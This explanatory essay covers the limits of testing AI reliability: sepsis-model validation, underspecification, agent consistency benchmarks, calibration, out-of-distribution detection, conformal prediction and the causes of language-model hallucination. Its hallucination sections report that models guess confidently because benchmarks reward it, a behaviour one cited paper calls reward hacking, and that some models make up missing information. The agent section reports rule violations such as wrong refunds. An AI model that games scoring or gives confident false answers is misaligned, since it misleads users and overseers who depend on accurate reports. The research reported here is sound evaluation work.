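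If the winner of the German traffic-sign contest had labelled all 12,630 test pictures correctly, the result would have supported an error rate below about 1 in 4,200. A car that passes 50 signs a day passes 4,200 in twelve weeks. Even that limit is too optimistic, because many of the pictures showed the same physical signs. A system that mislabels one picture of a sign tends to mislabel others of the same sign, so the pictures aren't independent trials.

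A model can label 3 million pictures quickly. Checking those labels is harder, because it requires a reference answer for each picture, and the reference answers have to be more accurate than the model. If 1 in 1,000 reference answers is wrong, nobody can use them to confirm that the model's error rate is one in a million.

### Ten billion hours

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would have a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

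Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Developers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs rarely cause a failure, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

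Testing takes much less time for systems that run rarely and that testers can run fast. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement takes 1.32 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one a month. A model that a doctor consults once a day is closer to these systems than to a flight computer. Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

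Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then observe t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run a further million without one is about 1 in 1,000. Greater confidence requires reasons from outside the test, such as a mathematical proof or a very simple design.

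Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, still held in 2000 that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Ashmore (2014) was more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He didn't expect quantification to be practical everywhere, but he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard that doesn't require it.

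These positions are compatible because testing works well for modest claims but cannot establish that a model almost never makes a particular dangerous error. A few hundred independent readings would be enough to check a figure like the 90% that European rules set for speed assistance. The arithmetic so far also assumes that test cases resemble those that arise in use.

### New hospitals and new cameras

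Distribution shift breaks that assumption, because some of the patterns that predict the right answer in the training data are absent elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor. A test set drawn at random from the same pictures contains the same ink, so this fault raises the test score. In use, the ink is missing because the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before a doctor has marked the lesion.

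The loss can be large. D'Amour and colleagues tested a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that labelled 75.9% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions, it got 25.9% right. A larger network with far more training data, called BiT, fell from 86.2% to 52.0%. (The comparison is a little unfair, since ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's classes and those may be harder than average.)

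The same gap between reported and local performance appeared in hospitals with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that used patients' electronic records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes the records software, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong and colleagues tested the model independently on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

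Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Shift is a likely cause of the difference from the developer's AUC, but perhaps not the only one, since the AUC also depends on how a team defines sepsis and dates its onset. A hospital couldn't have worked out its own results from the developer's figure. These numbers describe an earlier version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

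### Groups inside the average

A score can be accurate for the population as a whole but badly wrong for part of it. The average weights each group by its size, so a small group barely changes it. In the traffic-sign contest, the overexposed right-of-way sign hardly affected the winner's score.

D'Amour and colleagues studied a classifier of skin conditions with a test set of about 4,080 cases. Only 109 came from patients with skin type V, the second-darkest of six types on a scale that dermatologists use. Getting all 109 wrong would have lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Reporting accuracy for this group separately helps, but 109 cases are too few for a precise figure. If the classifier scored 70% on them, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. Having too few test cases limits claims about rare errors,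 and within a small group it limits claims about common errors too.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of the classifier that differed only in random starting weights for the last stage of training. Some copies had wider gaps between skin types than others. For type IV, with 798 cases, the copies varied more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the variation for types II, III and V. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge by calling it exploratory. With four groups to test, chance alone would give at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time.

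Developers can report results by skin type because they know to look for it, but few would have thought to report results separately for signs with a washed-out yellow centre.

### Fifty networks with the same score

The variation between those ten copies is itself a problem. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Trained on the speed-limit signs with a faint grain on every 50, one model might learn to read the digits and another might learn to detect the grain. Both would get every test picture right, but a new camera that blurs fine detail would cause only the second to misread signs. The test data contain no 50 without the grain and no other sign with it, so the score can't distinguish the two models.

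With underspecification, chance differences in training determine how a model solves the task, so a developer who repeats the same procedure may get a model that fails differently. In the ink case, using the ink improved the score, so any well-trained model would tend to use it, and all of them would fail in the same way.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also made 30 copies of BiT that varied only in the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial damage. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

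| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. A buyer couldn't have used ImageNet scores to pick the better copies, because the correlation between those scores and accuracy on damaged pictures was too weak to distinguish from zero.

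The ObjectNet row helps show how much underspecification explains. All the ResNet-50 copies lost about 50 points, and they differed from one another by only a fraction of a point, so nearly all of the loss in average accuracy comes from what the copies have in common. The copies differed more in which pictures they got wrong: two copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

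Medical models have the same weakness. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration (how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy) on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the fifth.

All these networks date from 2020 or earlier and are small by current standards. The larger one lost much less accuracy on damaged pictures, but its copies still varied, and on pictures with changed contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification might account for a growing share of the remaining problem as models improve. They propose testing each finished model directly for the behaviour its users need, and some of their findings suggest developers could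 train for that behaviour without lowering the ordinary test score.

### The same task, run again

The models discussed so far, once trained, always give the same answer to the same input, but many newer systems don't. In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking, and may act differently each time it gets the same task.

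Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models often choose each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, but setting it to zero doesn't remove all variation. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The order can change with how many other users' requests the server is processing. If two candidate words have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and that word affects all the agent's later actions.

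Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, with the same request and the same policy. They measure such behaviour with a consistency score. If p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, then

consistency = average over tasks of (2p_t − 1)²

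A task that the agent always or never completes contributes 1, and a task it completes half the time contributes 0. The refund request contributes 0.04. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1, so the score doesn't measure quality.

Two agents with 90% accuracy can have very different consistency scores. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its consistency is 0.64, and if a company gives it the same task eight times, it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding every time. The other agent always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the other, so its consistency is 1 and it would succeed all eight times on any task it can do.

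The second agent is much easier to manage because its operators can find the tasks it fails and give them to people, which the first agent's operators cannot do. But this advantage appears only when tasks recur. If the eight tasks are all different and drawn at random from a large pool, each agent completes all eight 43% of the time, and a benchmark that runs each task once gives both the same score.

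### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliability has changed by testing 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct final state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

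Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed that setting. The researchers then reworded each instruction five ways, made a fifth of the calls to outside tools fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used another language model to check the records for broken rules, such as a refund to a customer whose identity the agent hadn't verified.

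From this they calculated twelve measures in four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time. Robustness is how well it copes with the altered conditions, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

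Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Consistency was particularly weak, and all 15 models often failed on one run at tasks they completed on another. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

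In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with failed tool calls and changed formats, but some unexpectedly did noticeably worse when the user merely reworded the request. Rewording lowered several models' accuracy a lot on GAIA, but most recent models lost little on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions, while a GAIA agent may search the open web, where a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different search.

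Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but calibration doesn't help an operator pick out likely failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. That requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

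The τ-bench improvement also started from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the tasks where they stated the highest confidence was no better than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to recognise their failures, though that ability wasn't improving.

The clearest progress was in safety. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

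Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of the work agents do, and the researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The language model that judged safety can be wrong. Other researchers might define the measures differently, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice.

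With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Running each task only five times also inflates the consistency score. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. This bias affects every model, so it probably doesn't explain the slow improvement, but true consistency is lower than the published figures.

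### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

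The objection is stronger for consistency than they allow. An agent with average accuracy a can't have a true consistency below (2a − 1)², which is its consistency when it succeeds equally often at every task. At 60% accuracy this minimum is 0.04, which is almost no use to an operator, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. High accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%.

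Separate measurement is still useful, because the minimum applies only to the tasks and wording in the benchmark. A model can do very well on those and fail when a customer phrases a request differently. Even rare failures also become likely at high volume. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and handles 100 independent requests a day will get through a day without a failure only 37% of the time. As models improve, people will probably also give them harder work, and accuracy on that work may stay well below 99%.

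### Tasks of sixteen hours and three hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To find it, METR times human experts on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success against task length. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so comparing the two horizons shows the effect of a stricter standard.

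METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, is at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 3 hours, a fifth as long or less. METR fits a logistic curve, in which each halving of the task length raises the log-odds of success by the same amount. Extending the curve through those two points to 99% success gives a task length of less than 4 minutes.

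That last figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. The 16-hour figure is also uncertain, since METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As of early September 2026, it had added no newer model to the page.

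Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's breakdown of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore resembled both of the 90% agents, failing some tasks every time and others only some of the time.

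The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger task set, the values changed somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. Both sets consisted mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though often with less robust data. Horizons there showed similar growth but very different lengths, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

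Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

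## Confidence scores and alarms as error detectors

An operator who knows that a model errs on 1% of cases still can't tell whether the answer on the screen is wrong. If the model gave a reliable warning with each doubtful answer, a person or a slower program could take over. Nearly every classifier already produces a confidence score, its highest softmax value, and a low score looks like such a warning.

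### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier is perfectly calibrated, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if for every confidence level p

P( label is right | confidence = p ) = p

Of 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this for every possible p, so testers sort the test cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

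ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · | acc(B_m) − conf(B_m) |

Here n is the number of test cases and |B_m| is the number in bin m. A bin that holds 200 of 1,000 cases, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the total.

Calibration describes groups of answers, so picking out individual errors requires discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three sign readers each label 1,000 signs and get 900 right.

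| Sign reader | Confidence | ECE (ten bins) | AUC | Errors among the 100 least confident labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on every sign | 0 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| B | 1.00 on 800 signs, all right; 0.50 on 200 signs, half right | 0 | 0.94 | about 50 |
| C | 0.99 on every right label, 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.089 | 1.00 | 100 |

Reader A is perfectly calibrated, but an operator who used its confidence scores to choose which signs to check would do no better than checking at random. Reader C's scores are far too high on the wrong labels, yet an alarm set at 0.985 would catch every error.

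Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. One likely reason is that a network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability it gives the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on a picture from 0.01 to 0.001. In one training run, the share of test pictures misclassified fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the test set rose.

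Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%, and T = 2 lowers it to 88%. Developers choose T using labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the highest score stays the highest. With two classes it also keeps the pictures in the same order from most to least confident, so the AUC doesn't change either, though with more classes the order can shift somewhat. A developer can therefore repair a model's calibration without making its errors easier to find. Similarly, among the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, newer ones were better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination.

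### Confident answers far from the training data

Low confidence would be most useful on inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, give high confidence on such inputs. Their scores are exactly linear within each of a finite number of regions.

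Multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each class's score changes linearly with α. Unless classes tie for the largest slope, one class's score pulls further and further ahead, and its softmax value approaches 1. Moving ten times as far out can raise a two-class model's confidence from 62% to 99.3%, even though the input is now much less like the training data.

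Temperature scaling only postpones this. With T = 10, a lead of 50 has the effect of a lead of 5, but the lead keeps growing. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence. Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with ones built from units that respond only near learned centres. Far from the data, the confidence of those networks falls to about 1/K for each of K classes.

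The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values are bounded. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that networks can label random noise confidently, so Hein and colleagues changed the training to discourage this. Half of each batch consisted of noise pictures, some made by shuffling the pixels of real ones, and the loss penalised any confidence on them. The network still gave high-confidence answers for pictures close to the noise it had trained on. A stronger version used PGD to find the picture near each noise picture that got the most confident answer, and penalised that confidence. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated photograph collections, while the error rate on the original task stayed about the same.

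*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score is designed to exceed the others far from the training data. It proves that this prevents confidence in the original classes from getting arbitrarily close to 1. That removes the problem in Hein's theorem, but most unfamiliar images a car encounters are not extremely far from its training data. For example, a sign from a neighbouring country may differ from a familiar one only in its typeface.

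### What a detector can learn about unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs from outside the training classes. Detectors commonly score each input and flag it if the score falls below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one such method. The score can be the softmax confidence or, for example, a measure of how close the input is to the training pictures. Developers might set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones pass too.

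A detector like this flags unfamiliar inputs, not errors. The winner of the German contest often misread the overexposed right-of-way sign. That sign belonged to a familiar class, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar classes would not have flagged it.

The harder problem is that developers can't collect examples of everything a system might meet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a detector trained only on familiar data can be sure to improve towards the best possible one. Let α be the share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar. The detector's average loss is

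R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in is its loss on familiar inputs and R_out its loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if some training procedure gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible R, given enough familiar data, for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration and for every α.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and, for each kind alone, some detector would be perfect. Suppose thick fog makes a fifth of familiar signs and a fifth of unfamiliar ones look identical. A detector that accepts foggy pictures is wrong about a fifth of the unfamiliar signs, and one that rejects them is wrong about a fifth of the familiar signs. Accepting is better when unfamiliar signs are rare and rejecting is better when they are common, but the training data doesn't show how common they will be. Whichever detector the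 procedure produces will therefore be wrong for some α, however many training pictures it uses.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this doesn't help much. A detector that accepts only pictures it saw in training will never accept an unfamiliar one, and with enough training it will have seen nearly every familiar one. But for 48-by-48 colour pictures with 256 brightness levels, that could require training on a sizeable part of the roughly 10^16,646 possible pictures.

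The results are more encouraging for narrower tasks. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable when unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, and they conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions using AUC, so choosing a threshold isn't the only source of difficulty.

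Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these theorems much more pessimistic than practical experience. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of training data to suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. Detection is therefore learnable in some settings where it had seemed impossible, but a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like may also not know how much data is enough.

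### Ninety real alarms and 495 false ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An alarm catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers. It therefore flags 90 errors and 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, and it misses 10 errors. Only 15% of its 585 alarms are real. In general, if e is the model's error rate, r the share of errors the alarm catches and f the share of correct answers it wrongly flags,

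share of alarms that are real = r·e / ( r·e + f·(1 − e) )

Improving the model makes this worse. If it makes only 10 errors in 10,000 cases and the alarm works as well as before, there will be 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% will be real. For half the alarms to be real at the original error rate, the alarm would have to wrongly flag only 0.9% of correct answers instead of 5%. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

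An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 85% can still be useful. Someone who checks all 585 flagged cases finds one error per 6.5 checks, compared with one per 100 when checking at random. This is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies the effort of 6.5 checks, provided the person checks the five-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first.

### Abstention and coverage

A system can also respond to low confidence by abstaining, that is, giving no answer and leaving the case to someone or something else. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. If the model in the example abstains on all 585 flagged cases, its coverage is 94.15%. Its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 1% to 0.11%, or 10 errors in 9,415 cases.

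A stricter threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage, but how much the error rate falls depends on discrimination. Reader B can abstain on its 200 doubtful signs and make no errors on the other 800. Reader A has the same confidence for every sign, so abstaining on a random share of them leaves its error rate at 10%.

The cases a system leaves unanswered still need handling. A clinic can send a doubtful scan to a second doctor, who will make some errors too. A car that abstains on a speed-limit sign has to either show no limit or keep showing the previous one, which may be wrong.

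### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that keeps a particular kind of error below a chosen rate. Instead of a single label, the system outputs a set of labels. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a tolerated error rate of 10%:

1. Train the classifier as usual and set aside 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
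2. For each of the 999, calculate 1 − p, where p is the softmax value of the right label. A high result means that the classifier gave the right label little support.
3. Sort the 999 results and take the 900th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For each new picture, output every label for which 1 − p is at most q.

For n calibration pictures and a tolerated error rate a, the threshold q is the k-th smallest result, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Here k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.2. A picture with softmax values of 0.55 for 50, 0.30 for 80 and 0.10 for 60 gets the set {50, 80}. A designer could have the car display a limit only when the set contains a single label.

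The guarantee is

P( the right label is in the set ) ≥ 1 − a

This works because, if all 1,000 pictures come from the same source, the new picture's result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and at any of the lowest 900 ranks it is at or below q. This holds even if the classifier is bad, though the sets will then be large.

The 90% is an average over all pictures, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of picture. If nine in ten pictures show signs in daylight, the sets could contain the right label for 97% of daytime pictures and only 27% of night-time ones and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate separately for day and night, but only if they think of the distinction and have enough pictures of each. The guarantee also doesn't cover single-label sets on their own. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain a single label and 100 of those labels are wrong, while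 the other 200 sets all contain the right label. The overall miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but a car that acts only on single-label sets is wrong 12.5% of the time when it acts.

A threshold's true coverage also depends slightly on which calibration pictures happen to be chosen. With 999 pictures, it typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

Distribution shift does more damage because the step about equal ranks no longer holds. If a new camera lowers the softmax values of right labels, more than 10% of the new results will exceed q, and the sets will miss the right label more often than promised. The procedure gives no warning when this happens. The sets may grow noticeably larger, but they can also stay small and be wrong on unfamiliar inputs that receive high confidence.

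### Why language models guess

A language model's wrong answers can be fluent and detailed. Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that these errors are hard to detect when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offered a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

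Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random plausible false ones, and use the model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is how often the model generates false statements, err_valid is how often it misclassifies statements in the test, |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V| / |E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. Ordinary pretraining also tends to make δ small. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false birthdays, even if its training text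 contains no mistakes.

The number of errors depends on how often the training text repeats each fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Statisticians have long used the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Country capitals appear often, and language models rarely get them wrong.

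Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, and abstaining scores 0. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is

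p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so answering at 60% confidence scores −0.6 on average, and answering at 80% scores 0.2.

### Objections to the incentive account

Simple arithmetic shows that grading rewards guessing, but not that grading causes most hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different.

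*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings, like benchmarks, can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. This is consistent with the explanation based on incentives, but it weakens the case that changing how benchmarks are scored would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that training models for right answers makes them worse at abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which used 20 datasets and found that training models to reason lowered their ability to abstain by 24% on average. That average covers only two pairs of models, so the exact figure means little. The models used the extra reasoning to make up information missing from the questions.

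*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account, arguing that language models have no built-in mechanism for detecting missing or false information, so incentives can't produce perfectly precise abstention. In its experiments, an external "Oracle" decided when the model could answer, and every answer it allowed was correct. This is good evidence for checking answers against a reliable outside source where one exists, but weak evidence against changing the incentives, since Kalai and colleagues never claimed that better grading would make abstention perfect.

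Other critics argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can always abstain. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows how both sides can be partly right. For some families of questions, a system that never hallucinates is possible, but it may have to abstain on a large part of them, so the mathematical limit is on how much it can answer.

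Penalising errors can also stall training. One common method generates several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model abstains every time, all the answers score the same, so none is reinforced and the model can get stuck. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and notes that another team had already reported an "abstention trap".

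A more practical objection is cost. In Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, a critic named Xing argues that paying for a model to assess its own uncertainty makes sense for critical business operations, where hallucinations cost far more than the extra computation. It is harder to justify in consumer products, because users may dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer.

### Asking a language model twice

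Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. In one condition, each model answered every question twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise.

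This check cut errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. The reason is easy to see with a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, with its wrong answers too scattered to match. Two answers are both right 36% of the time and otherwise disagree, so errors fall from 40% to almost nothing while right answers fall from 60% to 36%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule into the question, the version with the check scored higher for every model and at every penalty, including zero. (At zero penalty the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

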